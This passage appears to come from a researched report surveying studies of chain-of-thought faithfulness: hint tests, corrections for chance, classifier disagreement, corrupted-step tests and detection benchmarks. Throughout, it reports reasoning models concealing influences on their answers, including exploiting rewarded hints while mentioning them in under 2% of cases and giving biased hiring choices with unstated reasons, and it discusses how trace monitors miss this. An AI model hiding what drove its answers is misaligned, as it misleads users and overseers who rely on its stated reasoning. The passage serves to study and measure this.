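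When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces on average and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. Both rates were higher than those of comparable models without reasoning training, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so readers cannot take a long, careful-looking trace as a sign of openness.

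Chen and colleagues also tried further training that rewarded only correct answers, which raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. Young reports that when training instead rewarded models for exploiting the hints, the models learned to do so but mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

### Correcting for chance

If an answer drifts to the hinted option by chance, the trace has no influence to report, and counting it as an omission would be unfair. Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the raw rate. Luo and colleagues give the adjustment as:

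Corrected rate = min(raw rate ÷ α, 1)

The raw rate is the share of traces that mention the hint among the answers that moved to it. α is the estimated share of those moves that the hint caused, and the answers that moved somewhere else provide the estimate. If a question has n options and the model's first answer was not the hinted one, a change of answer can land on the hint or on any of n − 2 other options. A model that changes its answers at random should land on each of these equally often, so:

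α = 1 − [moves to other options ÷ (n − 2)] ÷ moves to the hint

Take an invented test with 1,000 four-option questions. After the hint, 200 answers move to the hinted option and 40 move to one of the two other options. Of the 200 traces, 50 mention the hint. The 40 moves come to 20 for each unhinted option, so about 20 of the 200 moves to the hint were probably chance as well:

α = 1 − 20 ÷ 200 = 0.9

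Raw rate = 50 ÷ 200 = 25%

Corrected rate = 25% ÷ 0.9 = 27.8%

This is the same as dividing the 50 mentions by the 180 answers that the hint probably moved. The correction is small because only 40 answers moved to other options. If 200 had, chance would explain about 100 of the moves to the hint, and the corrected rate would be 50%.

The formula assumes that random changes spread evenly over the options. They may not, because a model undecided between two answers will mostly switch between those two. *CRoS* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by using open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance, and by keeping only questions the model gets right without a hint.

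### Twelve open-weight models

Chen and colleagues' figures covered two reasoning models. Young extended the test to 12 models from nine developers, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer.

Hints changed 10,276 answers, excluding the visual hint, which changed only 186. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% of the traces for these answers as relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

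The next table breaks the results down by hint. Each row covers 5,976 questions. The last column, calculated from Young's counts, gives the share of those questions where the model adopted the wrong answer and the judge found no acknowledgement of the hint.

| Hint | Answers moved to the hint | Of these, acknowledged | Moved without acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer key | 54% | 79% | 11% |
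| Automated grader | 47% | 78% | 11% |
| Professor's opinion | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Metadata | 26% | 70% | 8% |
| Model's own earlier answer | 11% | 36% | 7% |

Models acknowledged the earlier-answer hint least often, but they seldom followed it. The professor's opinion changed about one answer in six without acknowledgement, more than any other hint. These are the two hints likely to appear in an ordinary conversation, since people often mention what they or someone they trust already think, and a long chat contains many of the model's earlier answers. For these two hints combined, the judge found an acknowledgement in only about half of the changed answers. The overall rate of 69.7% is higher because it includes so many cases with leaked answer keys.

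DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' test. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made models more likely both to follow them and to mention them. The model behind the service may also have changed, and the judges applied different criteria.

### What appears in the final answer

These rates describe the trace, which most consumers never see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the traces and the final answers separately for keywords such as "professor" or "unauthorized". Among 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer, the keywords appeared as follows:

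| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen a sign of the hint in about a third of these cases, though this varied widely by model. The keywords appeared in 93% of the reasoning traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B but in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B left them out of the answer in only about a fifth of cases. The professor's opinion appeared in the final answer more often than the other hints did.

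Young's keyword search may overstate the gap between reasoning traces and final answers. Some of the keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", can appear in text that has nothing to do with the hint, and a trace of several thousand words is more likely to contain one than a short answer. A final answer also isn't meant to record everything the model considered. But a shopper who is told "14 days" would want to know that the figure came from their own guess, and a reasoning summary will help only if it includes that detail.

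In an experiment with 11 leading models and more than 9,000 cases, the models almost never mentioned the hint unprompted but reported noticing it when researchers asked directly. These reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because the hint is still in the conversation and a model can find it there whether or not it affected the answer. Telling the models that someone was watching did not make them disclose hints more often. Requiring them to report hints did, but they also reported hints that did not exist and gave less accurate answers.

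### Cues that arrive through emails and other tools

A chatbot that can read a person's email or browsing history may pick up cues that the person never typed. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called FACE-Eval, whose questions have no single right answer. In one, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue suggests that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appears either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as an email search. It is either an explicit summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model has to infer that preference.

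The researchers counted a trace as open only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer, so naming the preference in passing was not enough. They then calculated how often the model followed a cue without recording that decision:

Unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

For example, if half of the answers follow the cue and the cue appears in 60% of those answers' traces, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the cue with no mention of it in their traces.

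All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, even though its wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Unrecorded adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for cues from tools. All 15 models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

Overall, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the cue. Each question appeared with both preferences, so a model that took sides at random would match the cue about half the time. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model already took a firm position without a cue, but some of the remaining matches may still be accidental, and a trace can't record a decision the model didn't make. The absolute levels are therefore doubtful, but accidental matches are a less likely explanation for the gap between tools and messages, which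 appeared in every model.

An instruction to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in unrecorded adoption for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the traces recorded cues in the user's message less often. Gema and colleagues also asked a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to distinguish tailored responses from untailored ones. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly a little over 70% of the time. Reading the trace as well as the answer improved this by at most about 2 percentage points, and for cues from tools the benefit was too small to detect.

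### Right hints, wrong hints and hints that take work

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, applies Chen and colleagues' corrected measure to newer commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The models followed incorrect hints much less often than correct ones, although Fable 5 followed more incorrect hints than the other Claude models tested. When models followed an incorrect hint, they were more likely to acknowledge it.

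Young reports a much larger gap in an earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, where the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Failing to acknowledge a correct hint misleads someone who wants a second opinion, even though it does not make the answer wrong. A shopper who guesses "30 days" and hears "30 days" back may take this as independent confirmation when the model has partly copied the guess.

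Most of these hints give the model an answer it can use without any working. Another LessWrong post, *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, looks at hints that are useful only after a substantial calculation. Earlier work on Google's Gemini models had found that they followed such hints hardly more often than they chose the same answers without them, and that they reasoned about the hints openly when they did. The post reports the same result for recent models from other developers. A model that needs the trace to work something out cannot easily leave that working out of it. This is encouraging for people who monitor AI systems for complicated wrongdoing, but a model can use a hint like "I'm fairly sure it's 14 days" without any working, so the trace may not mention it.

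### What counts as a mention

In hint tests, software usually decides whether a trace mentions the hint, because there can be thousands of traces to check. Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*. Suppose a trace begins "The professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" and then argues its way to C. The criteria in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* accept any reference to a professor, so this trace would pass. Luo and colleagues' judge accepts a trace only if it uses the suggestion as a reason for the answer, so this one would fail. The rubric in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) is stricter still in one respect, because doubtful cases count as failures.

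Young measured how much this matters in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) by running three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for 38 fixed word patterns. The second added a panel of three language models to judge the traces where the search found nothing. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

| Hint | Word search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
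|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's own earlier answer | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Leaked answer key | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Automated grader | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| All hints | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

(The word search's results for the separate hints imply an overall figure of about 82%, so the paper's 74.4% does not match them.)

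The disagreement over the professor is almost entirely one-way. In 883 traces the panel method found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened in two. Young also calculates Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of traces when the hint was the professor's opinion. They would agree on about 53.7% by chance, given how often each returns "yes", so κ is only 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The κ for the grader hint is 0.42.

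The choice of classifier can reverse the order of two models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel method and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% or 74.8% on identical traces, depending on the classifier. Differences between the rates in two papers may therefore reflect the classifiers instead of the models, and a single figure such as "39% faithful" means little without the classifier's instructions.

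Comparisons are more trustworthy when several judges agree on them. Seed-1.6-Flash came last with all three of Young's classifiers. With each classifier, at least one in six traces did not acknowledge the hint. Gema and colleagues scored their traces with a second judge, which gave every model a higher rate but confirmed their main findings about tools and inferred preferences.

The stricter and looser standards are both useful. A trace that mentions the professor at least alerts the reader that the question included the professor's opinion. But if the model writes that it will work out the answer independently and then gives the professor's wrong answer, the trace may reassure the reader more than one that never mentions the professor.

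### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) accept the counts but dispute how to interpret them. Their paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replies to a 2025 paper whose title declared that chain of thought is not explainability. They argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's calculation is spread over billions of numbers, so any account of it in a few paragraphs has to leave things out. A trace can omit the hint and still correctly report other things that mattered.

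They first ran the usual test on three small models, with the usual result that at least 80% of the relevant traces did not mention the hint. They then applied other measures to these failed traces, such as replacing the trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed. By one measure, more than half of the failed traces counted as faithful for some models.

Their next argument rests on repetition. If a model leaves out the hint only for lack of space, they reason, some of its other attempts at the same question should include it. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that followed the hint. If n responses remain and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is:

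faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the two other small models stayed below 50%. The small models' rates barely rose for the metadata and black-square hints.

Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness and the flat lines as a sign of real unfaithfulness. But a rise is weak evidence of incompleteness, because the measure goes up with k whenever a model mentions the hint even occasionally. If each response has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is under 2%. Differences in how often models mention each hint are enough to produce both the steep and the flat lines. Even when the measure is high, the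 shopper with the kettle sees only one trace, which may not mention the hint.

Their third argument is the most persuasive. It separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer, one direct and one through the trace. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

Direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(plain question, original trace)

Indirect effect = p(plain question, trace written after the hint) − p(plain question, original trace)

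In the kettle example, suppose the model gives "14 days" a probability of 5% with the plain question and its original trace. Adding the shopper's guess but keeping the original trace raises this to 15%, a direct effect of 10 percentage points. Removing the guess but supplying the new trace, with its argument about online orders, raises it from 5% to 60%, an indirect effect of 55 points. The guess would then influence the answer mainly through the argument about online orders, although that argument never mentions the guess.

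Using only traces that did not mention the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found that the opinion still affected the answers of all three small models indirectly, through the trace. In these cases, the trace influenced the answer and did not just justify it afterwards. With the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits a post-hoc explanation much better. Results for two larger models were mixed, and in one of them, traces written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

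Their own judge was poor at spotting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the traces it flagged contained one, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. They repeated the comparison with other measures on traces that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

So the hint test shows that a trace left out something decisive, but not that the trace was invented or that the model ignored the trace. Even an indirect effect can mislead readers. If the shopper's guess biases the argument and the argument then produces the answer, a reader of the trace sees what looks like an independent legal reason. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up mostly unnoticed over many sentences, in which case no single sentence would look wrong.

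### Checking the reasons a model does give

Luo and colleagues distinguish an incomplete explanation, which leaves out a factor that influenced the answer, from an unsound one, which cites a factor that did not. Hint tests can detect only the incomplete kind. To detect both, researchers change the factors mentioned in a model's stated reasons and check whether the model behaves as those reasons imply. If a model says it rejected a flat because of the rent, lowering the rent should make it more favourable, and changing something it called irrelevant should make no difference. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a general requirement that a model's description of its own behaviour should match what it does on related inputs.

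In an example that Luo and colleagues reproduce, Katie Matton and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man with one set of qualities and a 26-year-old woman with another. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited the candidates' traits and skills in 85% of trials, age in 62% and gender in none. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The younger candidate should have kept the lead if the choice had depended on traits and age.

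Changing the gender raised the older candidate's chances from 26% to 70%, and no explanation mentioned gender. A bank that lets a language model refuse loans could run the same check on the reasons it plans to send to customers.

Matton and colleagues turned this into a score. For each factor, they measured how much the answers shifted when the factor changed and how often the explanations cited it as an influence. The score is the correlation between the two. It is close to 1 when the explanations mostly cite the factors that affect the answers, and lower when they cite factors that don't.

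Another score asks whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's next answer. A second model guesses how the first will respond to a changed question, once with the explanation and once without:

Prediction gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the gain is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. A negative gain means the explanation made the predictions worse. Luo and colleagues took this measure from a 2026 paper by Harry Mayne and colleagues, who concluded that models' explanations do help predict their behaviour.

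Luo and colleagues got less favourable results from two small models, on questions they had selected because a hint had changed the answer. They also tried two remedies. The first was an instruction to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. The second, which they call a removal wrapper, uses another model to delete from the question everything not credited in the first explanation, then asks the question again. The table shows the results.

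| Measure | Model | No remedy | Told to ignore opinions | Removal wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint mentioned (corrected) | Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 2% | 100% |
| | Gemma-4-12B | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Correlation score | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| | Gemma-4-12B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Prediction gain | Qwen3.5-9B | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| | Gemma-4-12B | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Without a remedy, Gemma's explanations clearly misled the predicting model, while Qwen's result could be chance. The instruction to ignore opinions improved the correlation score but reduced the mention rate almost to zero, so a developer who looked only at mentions would have concluded that the instruction made the explanations worse. The 100% in the last column follows from the design of the wrapper, which deletes every hint that the explanation doesn't mention. Any hint that still affects the answer must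 therefore be one that the explanation credited.

The wrapper did less well on questions about social stereotypes, where many of the differences were within the margin of error. With the wrapper, the larger of two Qwen models left 6 influential factors out of its explanations, down from 12. The smaller model left out no fewer, and it cited different factors on each attempt. The wrapper also does not address reasons that a model cites but did not use, and deleting one fact can change the meaning of the others.

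The wrapper changes the answer to fit the explanation instead of trying to make the explanation more honest. A shopper can do something similar by opening a new conversation and asking how long they have to return a faulty kettle, without saying what they think the answer is.

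## Testing chain of thought by changing the reasoning

Hint tests change the question and let the model write its own reasoning. Researchers can also keep the question the same and edit the reasoning. If the written steps produce the answer, damaging them should change the answer. If the answer stays the same however the steps are edited, the model may have reached it some other way.

Such edits are possible because a trace is part of the model's input text. A researcher who controls that input can replace the trace with a damaged one, and the model will generate its answer from that.

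### Four tests on one phone contract

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set out four tests that later researchers still use. An invented question shows how they work. A customer asks for the total cost of a 24-month phone contract at £18 a month, with the first three months at half price and a £30 joining fee. The model writes:

1. Three months at half price cost 3 × £9 = £27.
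2. The other 21 months cost 21 × £18 = £378.
3. Together that makes £405.
4. Adding the £30 fee gives £435.

Suppose two models write exactly this trace. Model A needs the steps to reach its answer, but Model B can get £435 directly from the question and doesn't use them.

| Test | What the researcher does | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Deletes steps 2 to 4 and asks for the answer | £459 | £435 |
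| Inserting a mistake | Changes step 2 to "21 × £18 = £398", deletes the rest and lets the model continue | £455 | £435 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords steps 1 and 2, deletes the rest and lets the model continue | £435 | £435 |
| Filler | Replaces all four steps with dots | £462 | £435 |

Given only the first reasoning step, model A adds £27 to the full price for 24 months. When the reasoning contains the planted mistake, it includes the extra £20 in its total. When dots replace the reasoning, it does not account for the half-price months.

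When the researcher cuts the trace short, model A's answer changes, which shows that the missing steps mattered. Model B's answer stays the same, which shows that it did not depend on those steps, so its reasoning may be post-hoc. The steps could still accurately describe how model B reached its answer, because it may have done the same multiplications and additions internally before writing anything down. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that reasoning which isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful.

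The planted mistake shows that the content of step 2 affects model A's answer. Model B's £435 is harder to interpret, because a model would give that answer whether it ignored step 2 or corrected the mistake.

Paraphrasing the reasoning tests whether a model stores useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, where no human reader would see it. If accuracy falls after rewording, the model may have been using such a code, or the paraphrase may have dropped a fact. This test can't distinguish between models A and B.

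The filler test checks whether extra calculation time alone helps a model. Each extra token gives the model another round of calculation, so a long trace might help even if its content were meaningless. If a model did better with a row of dots than with no trace, it would be doing useful calculation that its written steps did not reveal. Zaman and Srivastava's three-dot test gives the model almost no extra time, so it measures reliance on the trace, not hidden calculation.

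### Results from 2023

Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant, using eight collections of multiple-choice questions. They generated 100 traces for each question, averaging four sentences each. For the first two tests, they damaged each trace at different points and recorded how often the answer changed. They summarised the results as an "area over the curve", which is roughly the average share of changed answers across those points. A score of 0 means the damage never changed the answer. The table shows results for five of the eight collections.

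| Questions | Cutting short | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The same model relied heavily on its steps for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, so a single faithfulness score for a model would not show how much its reliance varies by task. Reliance also did not match how much the steps helped. They changed many answers on both LogiQA, where they barely improved accuracy, and HellaSwag, where they reduced it.

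Rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals. This is good evidence against hidden calculation and hidden codes in that model, but developers had not trained it to write the long traces that are now common. Lanham and colleagues also had no independent view of what the model was computing, so they could not check any of the tests against it.

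### Measuring a loss of confidence

A planted mistake might leave the answer at £435 but make the model much less sure of it. To detect such effects, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced Normalized Logit Difference Decay, or NLDD. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before the software converts the scores into probabilities. The method first measures the correct answer's lead over its closest rival:

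LD = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) ÷ S

It then calculates how much of that lead disappears when someone corrupts a step:

NLDD = (LD with clean steps − LD with a corrupted step) ÷ |LD with clean steps| × 100

S is the typical spread of the model's logits. Ye and colleagues include it to make different models comparable, but it cancels out of the second formula because it divides every term. If the lead falls from 8 to 2, NLDD is 75. A value of 0 means the corruption had no effect, and a value above 100 means the model now ranks a wrong answer above the right one. A negative value means the corruption made the model more confident in the right answer.

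The researchers corrupted one step at a time, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "32 eggs", and deleted the steps after it. They used 100 problems per task and kept only those the model had answered correctly. The table shows the average NLDD for school maths problems (GSM8K) and for logic puzzles about imaginary creatures (PrOntoQA).

| Model | School maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
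| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

Llama and DeepSeek both solved the logic puzzles, but when their reasoning was corrupted, DeepSeek lost about four times as much of its lead as Llama did. A reader who saw only the correct answers and tidy reasoning traces would not notice this difference.

A model that ignored its reasoning steps would score close to zero. Gemma's score was negative, so its steps did affect its output, but in a direction that nobody could predict from reading them. Ye and colleagues instead interpret the result as post-hoc rationalisation.

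The paper also reports that corruption does most damage 70–85% of the way through a trace, a point it calls the "reasoning horizon", and suggests that developers could cut the steps after it. The horizon ranges more widely in individual models, from step 5 of 8 to the last of 16 steps, where there would be nothing left to cut. The authors acknowledge another weakness in the design. If corrupting a step has little effect, the model may not rely on that step, or the earlier steps may already have been enough.

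### Damaging the steps of commercial models

NLDD requires access to logits, so outsiders can't use it on the leading closed models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a method that needs only the text of the answers, at a cost of one or two dollars per model and task. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and checked whether it reached the same answer, which they call sufficiency. The two combine into a score:

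Score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

On school maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 87.5% and a sufficiency of 1.7%, for a score of 0.86. Claude Opus 4.6 had a necessity of 4.8% and a sufficiency of 88.7%, for a score of 0.005. On 486 medical questions, removing any one of Claude's steps changed the answer less than 2% of the time, so a patient might read 11 careful diagnostic steps when the model would have given the same answer with any one of them removed.

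A trace can be useful even when its necessity is low. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 had a necessity of about 1% on maths, but its accuracy fell from 96% to 2% when it had to answer without any steps. It relied on the trace as a whole but not on any particular sentence. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and reserve "decorative" for steps that don't matter individually or together. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call most steps decorative because each has little effect on the model's prediction.

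When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes reasoning steps matter. The high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 support this. Their other example, Grok-4, does not, because they classified it as lacking such training based on its behaviour in the tests. xAI has not disclosed how it trained the model.

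In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini tested eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic by planting errors in their reasoning as well as deleting steps. Saffarini damaged each model's own trace on 30 problems in four ways, making 1,320 trials. Saffarini's companion paper, *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, lists the four types of damage as an arithmetic error, a reversed piece of logic, a swapped fact and a deleted step. Each model then had to give two answers, one that followed the damaged reasoning and one worked out from scratch.

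The study counted 56.1% of trials as faithful. The rate was 67–69% for the newest models, 50–59% for older ones and 35–42% for the smallest. In about a fifth of trials, the model could repeat the damaged reasoning when asked, but its own answer did not change. Saffarini calls this decorative reasoning. The higher rate in newer models is encouraging, but it may partly reflect that they follow instructions better, since the test requires a model to follow flawed reasoning when told to.

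Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, asked four models to answer 100 school maths problems, both with and without writing out the steps. The two answers differed 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures need caution because Claude's rate rose to 89% when Mehta generated five traces per problem instead of one. The test scores each trace separately, so generating more should hardly change the average, and such a large jump suggests a fault in the measurement.

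### What changed and unchanged answers can prove

Neither a changed nor an unchanged answer shows conclusively whether the model used its stated reasoning. An unchanged answer may mean that the model ignored its steps, or that it used them and corrected the error. Similarly, an accountant who finds "21 × £18 = £398" while following a calculation will correct it and still arrive at £435.

It is unclear how often models do this. When Saffarini asked the eleven models whether a damaged trace contained an error, they detected one only 4.1% of the time with a hint and 1.5% without. Those rates would make deliberate repair rare, but detection appeared to exceed 95% when the traces used a fixed "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template. Saffarini attributes this to the models matching text instead of checking the reasoning. Because the detection rate depends so much on layout, it can't establish how often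 models deliberately repair errors. A model might also recalculate a figure correctly without being able to report that the original was wrong.

Edited traces may also be unlike anything the model would write. A model that never makes simple multiplication errors has rarely had to continue from one, so its response may show how it handles strange text rather than how it normally reasons. Ye and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding corrupted steps to which the model assigned too low a probability, or whose length differed from the original's by more than two tokens. Some of the problem remains, because a false step in an otherwise correct solution is unusual even when it reads smoothly.

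A changed answer is also ambiguous. Lanham and colleagues noted that models usually state the answer near the end of the trace. If a researcher changes "£435" to "£455" in step 4 and the model answers £455, the model may only have copied the last figure. Step 4 clearly affected the answer, but the result doesn't show whether the model used steps 1 to 3.

A step can also affect the answer without being the real reason for it. In the kettle example, deleting the argument about online orders would change the answer, so the trace would pass a removal test even though it leaves out the shopper's guess.

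### Whether a reader can tell which steps matter

Researchers can avoid unnatural edits by stopping a trace at a given step and letting the model finish it many times. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used this approach to measure how much each step mattered and then tested whether its importance was visible in the text. Their measure, called advantage, comes from reinforcement learning:

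Advantage of a step = P(original answer | trace including the step) − P(original answer | trace before the step)

Suppose 30 of 50 fresh continuations from step 1 of the phone calculation end in £435, and 47 of 50 do so from step 2. Step 2 then has an advantage of 0.94 − 0.60 = 0.34.

Du and colleagues applied this to maths problems, with 50 continuations after every step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model wrote two similar sentences that each began by mentioning a possible error. One had no effect, but the other led the model to find a sign error in the position of a point and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

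For the smallest model with its reasoning mode off, 1.8% of steps were consequential. The researchers asked other language models to identify these steps from the text, and also trained some for the task. When the final answer was wrong, 55–60% of the steps that the trained models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the maximum possible given measurement noise. When the final answer was right, the figure was 8–16%, although a perfect ranking could have reached about 72%. Consequential steps may be easier to identify in wrong solutions because they are often the steps that state the answer.

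The readers in this study were all language models, so it does not show how well people would do. But it does suggest that a fluent trace contains few clues about which of its steps mattered, and people would have to judge from the same text.

A necessary step can also have an advantage of zero. If all 50 continuations from step 2 add £27 and £378 correctly, writing out that addition in step 3 has no advantage, because the model was certain to do it anyway. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, but also describe problems with a high chance of success from the first step as "effectively solved" before the response begins. A model may be likely to succeed and still need the intermediate steps, just as a pupil who is 95% likely to get a sum right may still have to do all the working.

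### Judging whether one particular trace is faithful

Average rates are of limited use to a customer with a single answer. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether anyone can tell if an individual trace is faithful. They collected more than 1,000 traces from four models on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions.

Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each trace independently, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed or felt unsure and refined their categories. In a third round, they checked each other's labels and discarded any case they could not settle. Final agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97), but the discussions and discarded cases will have helped raise it. The experts labelled more than 300 traces unfaithful, based on eight signs. The most common signs were skipped steps (24% of cases) and selective explanation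 (20%).

Shen and colleagues then compared eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful traces, using a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of flagged traces that the experts labelled unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful traces that the detector flagged. The table gives some of the F1 scores for algebra problems, out of 100.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
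|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 37.4 | 13.6 |
| Cutting short | 53.3 | 30.3 |
| Inserting a mistake | 66.7 | 40.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 42.9 | 20.0 |
| Removing steps | 46.2 | 15.4 |
| Language model judging the whole trace | 67.8 | 41.6 |

Language-model judges generally did best across the four subjects, though they still made many mistakes. Planting errors worked almost as well for algebra, where each step depends on the last, but was less reliable for factual questions. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful traces, which would explain the lower scores for Gemini. Gemini's scores are also lower because F1 tends to drop when there are fewer unfaithful traces to find, as the scores for random guessing show.

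*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) audited the released data and found that the labels were closely tied to whether the answer was right. About 69% of the unfaithful traces ended in a wrong answer, though the counts in the original paper imply about 52%. Given one faithful and one unfaithful trace, someone who knew only whether each answer was right could pick out the unfaithful one about 70% of the time. No measure based on probing or damaging the steps did better. A language-model judge scored 78% overall, but it scored 83% among traces with correct answers and only 68% among those with wrong answers, where a warning would be most useful.

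A score based on removing steps ranked pairs correctly only 35% of the time, worse than chance, because faithful traces with correct answers were the least sensitive to missing steps. Angdembay and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a model which has really solved a problem can work out the missing step again. A model with a made-up justification may have no other way to reach its answer.

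The removal score could still be right despite this conflict, because the experts could not see inside the models either. They labelled traces by signs in the text, and model B's neat phone calculation shows none of those signs. A language-model judge that reads the same text as the experts has an advantage in predicting their labels. Its 78% may therefore reflect how plausible a trace is to experts more than how faithful it is.

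### Why harder problems increase reliance on the steps

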